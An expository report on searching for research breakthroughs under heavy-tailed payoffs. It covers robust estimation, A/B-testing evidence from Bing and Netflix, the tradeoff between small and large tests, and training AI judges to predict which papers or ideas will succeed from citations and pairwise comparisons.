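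When the variance is infinite, robust estimators can make very large errors much less likely, but they can't make the estimate converge faster. Bubeck and colleagues assume that the payoffs have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, meaning that the average of the payoff raised to that power is finite. The error then shrinks as n^−(ε/(1 + ε)). For a Pareto distribution, 1 + ε can be anything below α, so this is essentially the rate derived above. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can beat that rate for all such distributions. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator* and similar work extend particular methods to infinite variance, but the same limit on the rate applies.

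Lugosi and Mendelson's proof for the finite-variance case shows the reason most clearly. They construct two distributions that almost always yield zero. On rare occasions, one yields a large positive value and the other an equally large negative one. A sample without either of these values looks the same under both distributions, so any estimator must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. Bubeck and colleagues use a similar pair for bandits, in which both options occasionally give the same large reward, but one gives it slightly more often. Each option has the same payoff pattern as a bold idea, with different probabilities and reward sizes.

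In a bandit problem, a learner can partly offset low estimates by exploring on purpose. Bubeck and colleagues' algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the option with the highest sum, so a little-tried option keeps getting chances. With finite variance, the algorithm's losses from choosing worse options grow only logarithmically with the number of trials, as they do with bounded rewards. But the constant factor still matters. With the numbers from the safe and bold example, the guaranteed limit on losses using Catoni's estimator falls below the loss from always picking the safe kind only after about 70,000 trials.

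A judge that scores individual ideas has a harder task because it must estimate how the average payoff varies with an idea's features. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) studies the simplest version, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features. Robust methods may make such a judge more stable, but no method can recover information about breakthroughs from data that contain none.

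### What clipping does to a bold idea

A simpler way to stabilize an average is to clip the payoffs, counting any payoff above a fixed ceiling as equal to the ceiling. This reduces the error but changes what the learner estimates.

If the ceiling is 10 days, a bold idea's rare success, once in 200 tries, is counted as 10 days, so bold ideas average 0.05 days while safe ones still average 0.5. Bold ideas then look worth a tenth as much as safe ones, when they are really worth twice as much. With 100 trials, the standard error of the clipped average is only 0.07 days, so the learner would be confident in a wrong estimate. Any ceiling below 100 days makes safe ideas rank above bold ones.

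With Pareto payoffs, the damage from clipping is more gradual. Two kinds of ideas with the same smallest payoff and tail indices of 1.1 and 1.3 have true means of 11 and 4.3 times that payoff. Clipping payoffs at 10 times the smallest lowers the means to 3.1 and 2.7, so the first kind's advantage falls from about 150% to 15%. Clipping removes the largest share of the mean from the kinds of ideas with the heaviest tails. For a kind with an index of 3, the same ceiling removes less than 1%.

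Test scores have a maximum of 100%, which clips payoffs even though no one chose to clip them. A designer who wants a stable estimate of the true average would do better to use a limit that rises as data accumulate, as the truncated mean does. The bias then eventually fades, although the example shows that this can take a long time.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

The average worth of a kind of idea is hard to learn because a few huge payoffs dominate it. Recognizing one of those payoffs when it occurs can be much easier. An idea that saves 200 days stands out even in a crude test, so a search may be able to find breakthroughs without an accurate estimate of how often they occur.

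Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, turned this observation into a theory of how to test ideas. An A/B test compares the behavior of users randomly given a new version of a product with that of users who have the old one. Start-ups often run many small tests and drop any idea without an outstanding result, while large companies prefer fewer tests with enough users to detect small effects. Azevedo and colleagues asked when each approach is right.

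In the model, a firm has a list of ideas and a fixed number of users to divide among the tests. The true quality of each idea is drawn from the prior, a distribution that describes what the firm expects before testing. A test with n users gives the true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ/√n. The firm then calculates the posterior mean, its best estimate of the quality given the prior and the test result, and implements every idea with a positive estimate. The payoff is the total quality of the implemented ideas.

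The best way to divide users among ideas depends on how the value of a test grows with its size. Suppose the average idea does slight harm, which is realistic for a mature product. If the tail is thin, a tiny test is nearly worthless because its result is too noisy to change the firm's default decision to reject the idea, so the firm does better to give all its users to a few ideas. If the tail is heavy enough, even a tiny test can reveal the outliers that hold most of the value, and the firm should test every idea.

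The dividing line is a tail index of 3, the point at which the third moment of the prior (the average of the cube) becomes infinite. An early draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), explains this with a rough calculation. Suppose the firm implements only ideas whose measured effect is at least 5 standard errors above the mean. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect is more than 7 standard errors above it. The test is therefore worth roughly the total value of the ideas beyond 7σ/√n. With a Pareto tail, the value beyond a cutoff x is proportional to x^−(α − 1), so

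value of a test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

When α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so returns diminish from the start. At α = 1.3, the value of a test grows as n^0.15. Doubling the size of a test raises its value by 11%, while spreading the same users over twice as many ideas raises the total value by 80%. At α = 4, the value grows as n^1.5, and spreading the users over twice as many ideas lowers the total value by 29%. This calculation applies to small tests. In very large tests, extra users only help to judge ideas whose effects are close to zero, where mistakes matter little, so returns diminish however heavy the tail is.

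Heavy tails therefore affect how best to search for ideas even when they aren't heavy enough to make averages unreliable. With a tail index between 2 and 3, the variance is finite and averages converge at the usual rate, but running many small tests is still worthwhile.

### What Bing's experiments showed

Azevedo and colleagues applied the model to experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They excluded experiments with signs of technical trouble and many others that didn't fit the model, which left 1,505. Further cleaning reduced the sample to 1,466. The average experiment had about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

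Most of the measured effects were tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the mean. People at Bing valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars, so that result mattered a great deal if it was real.

To separate true quality from measurement error, Azevedo and colleagues fitted a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has Pareto-like tails. The tail index equals the distribution's degrees of freedom. For the success rate, the 2018 draft put this index at 1.15. The team's overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses parameters close to their benchmark estimates, including an index of 1.31. Both values are far below 3 and imply an infinite variance.

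*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the paper as attributing 74.8% of the historical gains to the top 2% of ideas. As a partial check, the fitted distribution with the 2019 parameters implies that the top 2% would provide about 58% of the gains if Bing implemented every idea that truly helped. Noisy tests make a firm miss many small improvements, which raises the share from large ones, so 74.8% is plausible though on the high side. Both numbers exceed the roughly 40% in a pure Pareto distribution with the same index, because many of Bing's ideas did harm and contributed no gains.

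The draft estimates that a test with 1 million users would deliver 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by 18.5% (17.05% in the version that the newsletter quotes). This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as those Bing already tests, and there is some evidence that they are. In some areas, an offline screening that included human ratings of quality rejected about 20% of ideas, but a preliminary analysis found that it predicted the results of real tests poorly. If such judgments predict results poorly, a company would gain more by testing the ideas they reject.

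The tail was much thinner on two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important than the success rate. The fitted index was about 4 for both, on the other side of the dividing line. This is weak evidence, because the measured long-run effects varied no more than measurement error alone would predict. The tests could hardly detect real long-run differences between ideas, so they reveal even less about the shape of the tail. The evidence for heavy tails at Bing therefore comes from measures that respond quickly, and it is unknown whether the long-run value of the same ideas is equally concentrated.

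### Which measured effects to believe

Among thousands of tests, the ideas with the best results tend to be a mix of good ideas and lucky ones. The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves each measured effect toward the prior mean by an amount that depends on how heavy the prior's tail is.

The correction shrinks every measured effect by the same proportion if the prior is normal, but with a heavy-tailed prior it should shrink small effects drastically and large ones only a little. In the 2019 example, the scale of the true effects is 0.003%, while the standard error of a typical Bing test is 0.0224%. A measured gain of two standard errors is therefore more likely to come from an ordinary idea and favorable noise than from an unusually good idea.

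Luck is a very poor explanation for a measured gain of five standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a gain that large about once in 3.5 million tests, while under the fitted prior about one idea in 300 truly has an effect of that size.

The overview gives the thresholds for implementing an idea in terms of the t-statistic, the measured effect divided by its standard error. If implementation costs nothing, the firm should adopt any idea with a t-statistic above 0.47, far below the usual threshold of about 2. The threshold rises to 2.39 if implementation costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, and to 3.61 if it costs as much as a 0.05% gain. At each threshold the estimated true gain equals the cost, so the thresholds also show how much the model shrinks the measured effects. The last column gives the corresponding estimates under a normal prior with roughly the same mean and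 variance as the Bing data.

| t-statistic | Measured gain | Estimated true gain, heavy-tailed prior | Estimated true gain, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.011% | 0 | 0.004% |
| 2.39 | 0.054% | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 3.61 | 0.081% | 0.050% | 0.031% |

Between the last two rows, the measured gain rises by 50%, but the heavy-tailed estimate rises fivefold. The normal prior overestimates the middle result by a factor of two and underestimates the largest.

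For outcome training, this suggests rewarding a proposer with the shrunk estimate instead of the raw measurement, which also rewards luck. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, analyze the same problem among engineers whose pay depends on launching features. If a feature launches whenever it passes a noisy test, an engineer can profit from testing weak features, since each has some chance of passing. Launch bonuses are still the best contract in some versions of their model, but companies have to choose the size of the bonus carefully.

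Shrinkage can work even when the prior is only roughly right. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a study from Amazon, compared Bayesian estimates with raw ones in simulations modeled on the company's A/B tests, with true effects drawn from a Student's t-distribution. The Bayesian estimates were generally better, even when the prior was wrong in some ways.

A large effect is trustworthy only if the measurement errors are close to normally distributed. A bug can produce an enormous apparent gain, and according to the 2018 draft, a few such flukes could make a thin-tailed distribution look heavy-tailed. For example, a change that slows a website down may make clicks easier to record, so engagement seems to rise as the product gets worse.

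Experienced testers are suspicious of outliers for this reason. Kohavi and co-authors, who have reviewed thousands of experiments at large companies, write that effects are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. They viewed a published claim about the benefits of rounded shapes in web design with "great skepticism". Such skepticism is compatible with heavy tails, since real outliers are rare too. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year but finds a simple feature worth more than $100 million a year only once every few years. An outlier is therefore worth a second, independent test before anyone relies on it, and because outliers are rare, retesting them adds few experiments to the total.

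The assumption of normal errors is less safe in small tests. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how many videos users of an online platform published, with 100 users in one group and 1,000 in the other. The distribution of the test statistic differed visibly from a normal curve, which makes false positives more or less common than the nominal rate. A firm that cuts its tests from 20 million users to 1 million probably avoids this problem, but an AI laboratory that compares two training methods with three runs each is much more exposed to it.

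### Whether the advice holds for AI research

Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings, especially smaller and newer products, without a similar analysis. AI research differs from Bing in several ways that affect the choice between small and large tests.

The weight of the tail may also vary between searches. The later nanoGPT speedrun records have a tail index of about 75, far above 3, which means a much lighter tail, so a search of this kind could favor a few careful tests. Crude tests would also miss gains as small as theirs. The case for many small tests is stronger in searches that might turn up something like the Transformer, where the tail may be much heavier. To tell which case applies, researchers need a record of every trial, including the failures. Automated research systems could easily produce such records.

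Running more tests can help even when the effects have no heavy tail. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted normal distributions, which have no heavy tail, to the effects in three groups of tests at Netflix. They still found that the company should test many more ideas with fewer users each, provided that tests cost nothing. With a normal prior there is a most efficient test size, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has enough for a great many tests of that size. They say the picture is more nuanced once tests have costs.

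Another difference is what it takes to set up a test. The basic model assumes that setup is free and that only ideas and users are scarce. According to the version quoted in the newsletter, running more, smaller tests would pay at Bing even if each cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. But Bing can apply a successful idea to its whole audience at once, and a 0.1% gain is worth tens of millions of dollars. An AI agent may use a lot of computing to write and debug the code for one idea, and making the experiment smaller doesn't reduce that computing.

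The most important difference between Bing and AI research is what a small test measures. At Bing, a test with fewer users gives a noisier estimate of the same quantity. In AI research, a smaller test usually means training a smaller model on less data, which can hide much of a breakthrough's payoff, as with the Transformer. Repeating the small experiment gives a more precise estimate of the payoff at that scale, but doesn't show the payoff at a larger one.

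A simple calculation shows when small tests are still worthwhile. Suppose a full-scale test uses 100 units of computing and always reveals a breakthrough, while a small test uses 1 unit and reveals a fraction q of them. If nothing else takes resources, small tests find more breakthroughs per unit whenever q is above 1%. Now suppose that preparing each idea takes 10 units, and that 2.5% of worthless ideas pass the small test by luck and go on to a full-scale test. Small tests then take about 13.5 units per idea, including the follow-up tests, and full-scale tests take 110, so q has to exceed about 12%.

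A laboratory could therefore be right to rely on small tests even if they miss most breakthroughs, as long as they are much cheaper than full-scale tests and ideas are plentiful. If good ideas are scarce, missing most breakthroughs does more harm. Relying on small tests also biases the record of successes, because it will contain only ideas that work at small scale. A laboratory can limit this bias by running full-scale tests on a random sample of the ideas that fail small ones. Those tests would also give it an estimate of q, though breakthroughs are so rare that the estimate would need a great many trials.

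## Learning to recognise breakthroughs from very few examples

Because breakthroughs are rare, averages are unreliable, and it is hard for a judge to work out what distinguishes breakthroughs from failures that looked just as promising beforehand.

In the running example, a bold idea has a 1 in 200 chance of success. The chance that 100 bold trials contain no success is 0.995^100, or about 61%. A learner needs 598 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

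A run of failures also rules out little. If n trials produce no success, the highest plausible success rate p at the 95% level is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 100 failures, the success rate could still be 3%. If each success saves 200 days, bold ideas could then save 6 days on average, 12 times as much as safe ones. A learner would need about 1,200 failures in a row to conclude that bold ideas are worth less than safe ones.

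### What a handful of successes can reveal

Suppose a judge describes each idea by 1,000 yes-or-no features, and each feature is present in a random half of all ideas. One feature is necessary for a breakthrough and the other 999 are irrelevant. Five breakthroughs will all have the necessary feature, but they will also share about 31 irrelevant ones by chance (999/2^5), and the judge can't tell which of these roughly 32 features matters. Ten breakthroughs will share only about one irrelevant feature, and twenty will almost certainly share none.

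Failures hardly help the learner identify the necessary feature. Only 1% of ideas with that feature succeed, so 49.75% of failures have it, compared with 50% for an irrelevant feature. The learner would need about 40,000 failures for that gap to equal one standard error, and by then it would have seen about 200 breakthroughs, many more than it needs.

A real judge probably needs more examples than this, because real features come in degrees and overlap, and a breakthrough may need several at once. Prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed. If a judge could rule out all but 30 of the features in advance, only about one irrelevant candidate would remain after five breakthroughs.

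### Why a weak judge can still be useful

Suppose 50 of 10,000 bold ideas are breakthroughs and the other 9,950 will fail. A judge who is right about 90% of each group flags 45 breakthroughs and 995 ideas that will fail. Only 45 of the 1,040 flagged ideas, or 4.3%, are breakthroughs.

More than 95% of the judge's recommendations are therefore wrong, but the flagged ideas are still 8.7 times as likely to succeed as bold ideas in general. A laboratory that tests only flagged ideas needs about 23 trials per breakthrough instead of 200. On average, each flagged idea saves 8.7 days, compared with half a day for a safe idea. For half of its recommendations to be right, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1 in 200 of the ideas that fail, which is difficult. Such a judge is useful for deciding which ideas to test first, though most tests will still fail.

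It is also hard to find out how good the judge is. If the test set contains five breakthroughs and the judge identifies all five, its true success rate on breakthroughs could still be as low as 55%. Adding more failures to the test set doesn't narrow that range.

### Measures that fit the top of a ranking

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is nearly useless here. A judge that rejects every bold idea is right 99.5% of the time.

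Researchers often use AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen breakthrough ranks above a randomly chosen other idea. A judge who ranks at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUC isn't affected by how rare breakthroughs are, but it counts every part of the ranking equally, while a laboratory tests only the top. Suppose judge A ranks 500 failures first, then all 50 breakthroughs, then everything else. Judge B ranks 25 breakthroughs first and scatters the other 25 at random.

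| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Breakthroughs among the top 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Breakthroughs among the top 1,000 | 50 | 27 |

Judge A is useless despite its excellent AUC if the laboratory can test only 100 ideas, but it is the better judge if the laboratory can test 1,000. A suitable measure therefore depends on k, the number of ideas the laboratory can test. It could be precision among the top k ideas or the share of the total payoff that those ideas capture. The second measure also accounts for the size of each success. When the tail is very heavy, however, one idea can determine the captured share, so a single test set may give a misleading value.

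Li and Jacobson (2026) reported measures of this kind in *MIRAI*. They trained a small neural network to predict a paper's citations from its title, abstract and publication date, using only information available by the end of 2023. They then ranked 62,555 papers from early 2024 by predicted citations over two years. For comparison, they asked two language models whose training data also ended in 2023 to estimate the citations. The average precision in the table is calculated by finding, for each paper that ended up in the top 5%, the share of top-5% papers among those ranked at least as high, and then averaging these shares.

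| Ranking by | Rank correlation | Average precision, top 5% | Share of citation impact captured by the top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI | 0.581 | 0.426 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.336 | 0.179 | 23.4% |
| Hermes 3 | 0.305 | 0.151 | 18.8% |
| Random order | 0 | about 0.05 | 5% |

Rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the whole predicted order with the true one. Li and Jacobson point out that it gives a lot of weight to the order of papers that hardly anyone cites. MIRAI's average precision is more than eight times that of a random order, so foresight about highly cited papers is clearly possible. The top 5% is a generous definition of success, though, because it includes ten times as many papers as the 0.5% in the running example. In Li and Jacobson's test on the top 1%, MIRAI also did much better than chance.

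### Problems with the record of past breakthroughs

A designer could take more positive examples from history, but past breakthroughs have little in common on the surface. The Transformer, Chinchilla scaling and Muon, for example, are quite different kinds of idea. Their most obvious shared property is their large payoff, which nobody could observe in advance.

The literature mostly omits the failed ideas that competed with famous breakthroughs. Suppose 80% of famous breakthroughs contradicted expert opinion at the time. A judge trained on them might learn to favor ideas that experts reject. If 80% of the failures also contradicted expert opinion, this preference would be useless, but the judge could learn that only from a record of the failures. Selective publication also makes success look more common than it is. If every breakthrough but only one failure in ten is published, a true success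 rate of 0.5% appears as 4.8% in the literature.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, collected a record without this gap. Six current AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each model had written down. Each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one processor, and the auditors rated its value from 0 to 3, so the record covers failures well but cannot show a heavy tail.

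Hindsight is another problem, because a language model may have read about how an idea turned out. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested six frontier models on ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. The prompts set the date to the original submission deadline. The models still said that 58% of the ideas reviewers had graded most novel had already been studied, compared with 28% of those graded least novel. They probably remembered the papers, since in a separate check they recognized 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel.

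Familiarity alone could therefore be a clue to quality, though it may not be a strong one. The models' novelty ratings separated high-graded ideas from low-graded ones about equally well whether or not the models recognized the paper, with an AUC of 0.67 or 0.68. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between how strongly models remember papers and how often those papers are later cited.

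Several benchmarks can't rule out hindsight. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, test models on 300 papers from 1996 to 2023, and some test modes let the models query bibliographic databases. A high score there shows a useful skill at appraising known work, but it doesn't show foresight. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that predicts papers' impact from the review stage, achieved a rank correlation of 0.65 on papers that first appeared after June 2024. Its developers warn that their training data ran through 2025, so this result doesn't show what the system could have predicted when the papers were submitted. *SoundnessBench* (2026) limits one of its tests to models with documented training cutoffs, but its developers say this only reduces the risk.

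Finally, each success changes what will work next. Once everyone uses Transformers, a proposal to replace recurrent networks with attention brings no further gain. A judge trained on old successes may therefore keep recommending improvements that the field has already adopted. Li and Jacobson's predictor became less accurate for papers from 2020 to 2023. The decline came from physics and mathematics, whose share of submissions was shrinking, while accuracy on computer science stayed stable.

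Waiting for reliable outcomes leaves even fewer examples to learn from. Li and Jacobson found that predictions of citations over five years were more accurate than those over one year, which they attribute to noise in early counts. But papers less than five years old don't have a five-year count yet. As a compromise, they trained one network on all horizons from one to five years, so it could use early counts from recent papers and the full five years from older ones.

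### Methods for learning from rare events

Resampling changes the mix of examples, for instance by discarding most of the failures or repeating the successes. Suppose a learner compares how common a feature is among k successes and among m failures for each success. The variance of the difference is roughly proportional to

(1/k) · (1 + 1/m)

Cutting the failures from 199 per success to 10 raises this variance by only about 9%, so a learner can discard most of its failures and train much faster. But no change to the failures can bring the variance below the 1/k term. Copying five breakthroughs a hundred times doesn't help either, because the copies add no new information and a flexible model may memorize them.

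Reweighting makes each success count more in training. If successes get a weight of w, a model that fits the data well multiplies its estimated odds of success by w. With w = 199, an idea whose true chance is 0.5% gets an estimate of 50%. This stops the model from rejecting everything. However, it raises the odds of every idea by the same factor, so the ranking a laboratory needs stays the same. To recover accurate probabilities, the user has to divide the estimated odds by w.

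A judge can also predict the size of the payoff, so that it learns the difference between a small success and a huge one. The usual training method minimizes squared error. If the judge correctly predicts an expected saving of 1 day for a bold idea and the idea then saves 200, the squared error is 39,601, about as much as 158,000 safe ideas contribute in total. One breakthrough can then pull the whole model toward features that the breakthrough had by accident.

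Most researchers avoid this by predicting the logarithm of the payoff, as Li and Jacobson do with ln(1 + citations). This makes training stable but changes the target. In the running example, the average of ln(1 + payoff) is 0.35 for safe ideas and 0.027 for bold ones. A judge that predicted these averages perfectly would score safe ideas 13 times as high, although bold ideas are worth twice as much on average. A possible remedy is to predict the chance of a breakthrough and its likely size separately and multiply the two, but the size estimate would still have to come from the few breakthroughs on record.

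Pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, can provide the prior knowledge that shortens the list of plausible features. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, studied perplexity, a signal from pretraining that measures how improbable a text is under a model. They computed it for the abstracts of more than two million papers that appeared just after five open models were trained, so the models could not have memorized them.

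Award-winning papers and papers on year-end lists of scientific breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others. But the papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, and their ratings from reviewers varied more. The correlation between perplexity and a paper's average rating was positive for every model tested, but as low as 0.03 for some. Perplexity therefore seems much better at identifying ideas with widely spread outcomes than at identifying good ones. It could help a laboratory find bold ideas, but the laboratory would still need another way to choose among them.

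### Forecasts of work after the training cutoff

The cleanest test of foresight gives a model only what was known at some date and scores it on what happened later, so scoring has to wait for the outcomes. Li and Jacobson's comparison needed two years of citations, by which time the language models in it were old. Nobody can yet run the same test on the models of late 2026.

Tests with shorter horizons have mixed results. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the impact of papers in three fast-moving areas of AI over 18 monthly windows ending in November 2025. Its measure of impact combines citations, public attention and the popularity of the released code, all on a logarithmic scale. Frontier language models did not reliably distinguish high-impact papers from ordinary ones. The paper's own model did better, with rank correlations mostly around 0.5. It represents each topic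 as a point that moves over time and gives high scores to papers that lie in the direction the point is moving. This is sensible for predicting popularity, but an idea that took a field in a new direction would probably score badly until the field had started to follow it.

In *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the best predictor of citations in a paper's first year reached a rank correlation of 0.53. An AI agent designed this predictor by repeatedly testing strategies for up to 12 hours. The predictor was off by 4.3 citations on average, while the average paper received only 5.8. Ajith and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the heavy tail of citation counts.

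Awards are closer to the usual idea of a breakthrough than a place in the top 5%. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, asked 11 models to sort papers from language-processing conferences into four tiers, from the lowest level of acceptance to best paper. On papers from 2025, after the cutoff, the best model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on older papers (47.2% against 29.5%), as one would expect if it had memorised the winners, but GPT-5.2 did much worse on them (3.5% against 28.7%). Ye and colleagues note that the two sets of papers may differ in difficulty, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap.

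Other studies have models propose ideas, then check whether researchers later pursued them. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scores each idea by the highest-impact later paper that closely resembles it. Ideas from a system that searched the literature scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from the same language model without search. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the two sets about equally. Among the ideas generated with search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29).

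Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be right, but Jiang acknowledges that the scoring favours conformity, since an idea that nobody pursued scores zero however good it is. The model may also have been trained on some of the work it was supposed to anticipate, because its training data ran to December 2023 and the later papers start in June 2023. One of the showcased matches, the image-generation method IP-Adapter, appeared in August 2023.

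Zhong and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with more than 90,000 proposals from six models. The proposals matched the ideas in papers from 2026 only about 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Models that might have seen the 2026 papers did no better than models trained earlier, so hindsight doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. The proposals often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but much less often shared a concrete method.

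Vague forecasts can also score well. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 624 forecasting rounds on 52 topics. The older Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, and the study could not determine how much of their advantage came from breadth. Gathering more evidence does not always improve judgment either. *ForeSci* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions such as which research bottleneck to attack. On it, AI agents that gathered evidence step by step did not consistently match later developments better than language models used on their own.

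### Learning from millions of papers

The best reply to the worry about scarcity is that a model can read far more than any person. Tong and colleagues drew their training comparisons from 2.1 million papers, which would take someone reading ten a day about 575 years. If the top 0.5% count as breakthroughs, that collection contains roughly 10,500 of them, enough to rule out many features that breakthroughs share only by chance. Ajith and colleagues similarly argue that the scientific record is a large source of training data.

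Li and Jacobson's results support this view. Their predictor is tiny by current standards and trains in about five minutes on one graphics processor. It still beat two much larger language models at finding highly cited papers, apparently because it had learned from the citation records of many earlier papers.

But examples are this abundant only when payoff is measured in citations. Millions of papers have citation counts, while only a few ideas have a measured compute saving, and reading more papers doesn't increase the number of breakthroughs like the Transformer. A judge trained on citations is useful for finding breakthroughs only if the features that attract citations also predict the payoff the laboratory wants.

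This may not hold for the boldest ideas. Zhang and Evans found that surprising papers received fewer citations in the short term, although they drew more attention from other disciplines. A judge trained on early citation counts could therefore learn to underrate the papers most likely to contain a breakthrough. Counting citations over a longer period should reduce this bias, but the training data would be older.

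Skill at ranking finished papers also may not carry over to untried ideas. Li and Jacobson had a language model write 32 proposals at a time and used their predictor to pick the best. A second language model rated the picks as more significant than unselected proposals, but no more novel or technically sound. It rated proposals chosen by a language model above the predictor's picks in 62% of comparisons and below them in 22%, with the rest tied. The proposals were untested, so these ratings don't show which method would find more breakthroughs.

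## Training judges on pairs of ideas and what pairwise labels leave out

A judge trained on pairs of ordinary results has many more examples to learn from than one trained only on rare breakthroughs. A laboratory that has measured 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs and label each one with the idea that did better. The labels also don't need a common unit. It is hard to say whether two extra points on a translation benchmark are worth more than 5% fewer errors in speech recognition, but it is easy to see which method did better on each benchmark.

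One hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, but each idea's result appears in 99 of them, and a complete ranking holds only as much information as about 525 independent yes-or-no answers. Pairing also doesn't make breakthroughs more common. Among 200 ideas with one breakthrough, only 199 of the 19,900 possible pairs include it, and the other 99% compare ordinary ideas with each other.

### Predicting which method wins on benchmarks

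Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same conference paper, since different papers often use different data and settings. A language model summarized each idea without its results. Because the label depends only on how many benchmarks each idea won, an idea that won narrowly on three and lost badly on two would count as the winner.

Fine-tuning on 6,000 such pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0%. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and both the original and fine-tuned models could search older papers for evidence. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

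A paper's own method usually beats the older methods in its tables, so a judge might learn to pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer or the older idea had won, and found that their system's accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. Other shortcuts mattered more. The system was right 81% of the time when the more specialized idea had won, but only 62% when it had lost.

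On the 45 pairs where panels of specialists did no better than chance, the system got 29 right and the panels got 22. The system also got 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished work right. Each of those pairs compared a baseline with a new prompting method that researchers had spent about 100 hours implementing. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the system can judge untested ideas.

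*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* addresses the narrower question of which of two methods scores higher on a particular leaderboard. After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. All the training leaderboards were in language processing. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, most of the advantage disappeared, with the best fine-tuned version at 49.1% and GPT-5 at 46.0%. Fine-tuning transferred better to Wen and colleagues' test pairs, where the best version reached 67.5% without further training.

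Training a judge to explain its choice doesn't seem to help. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, its accuracy was only 48.0%. They suspect that the reasoning was mostly unsound, because the model had been near chance before fine-tuning. In the leaderboard study, models that reasoned before answering reached at most 72.7%. One of them began to give superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

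### A judge and a proposer trained on citations

Tong and colleagues had far more pairs because they compared papers by citations. They paired papers from the same subfield and period, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge writes out its reasoning before it chooses a paper. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts at each pair and a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

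For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 pairs whose citation counts differed by more, by at least 32 citations and at least half of the higher count. Training raised the accuracy of their larger Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. The difference of 11 pairs is too small to show which model is better, and GPT-5.4 was ahead on computer science papers, by 87.5% to 83.5%. The trained model's result is still impressive for a model with only 30 billion parameters.

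The judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training pairs ended, scoring 83.1%. It scored 81.4% on papers that appeared after the underlying model was released, so it can't have relied on having seen them in training. It also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member, which suggests it had learned more than which authors are famous.

A smaller version of the judge then supplied the win rates for training the proposer, which wrote eight follow-up ideas for each of 4,000 seed papers. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but a majority vote of three other language models preferred the trained proposer's idea to the untrained one's for 81.5% of seed papers. A proposer trained with an untrained judge won 73.0% of such comparisons, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points.

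An abstract usually reports the results, so a judge that reads abstracts has information that a researcher deciding whether to try the idea does not. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on descriptions that contained only the question, motivation, method and planned experiments. On pairs of closely related papers from 2025 and 2026, Tong's judge picked the more cited one 60.6% of the time, the best score among 23 existing evaluators. When choosing the most cited of four papers, it was right 31.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

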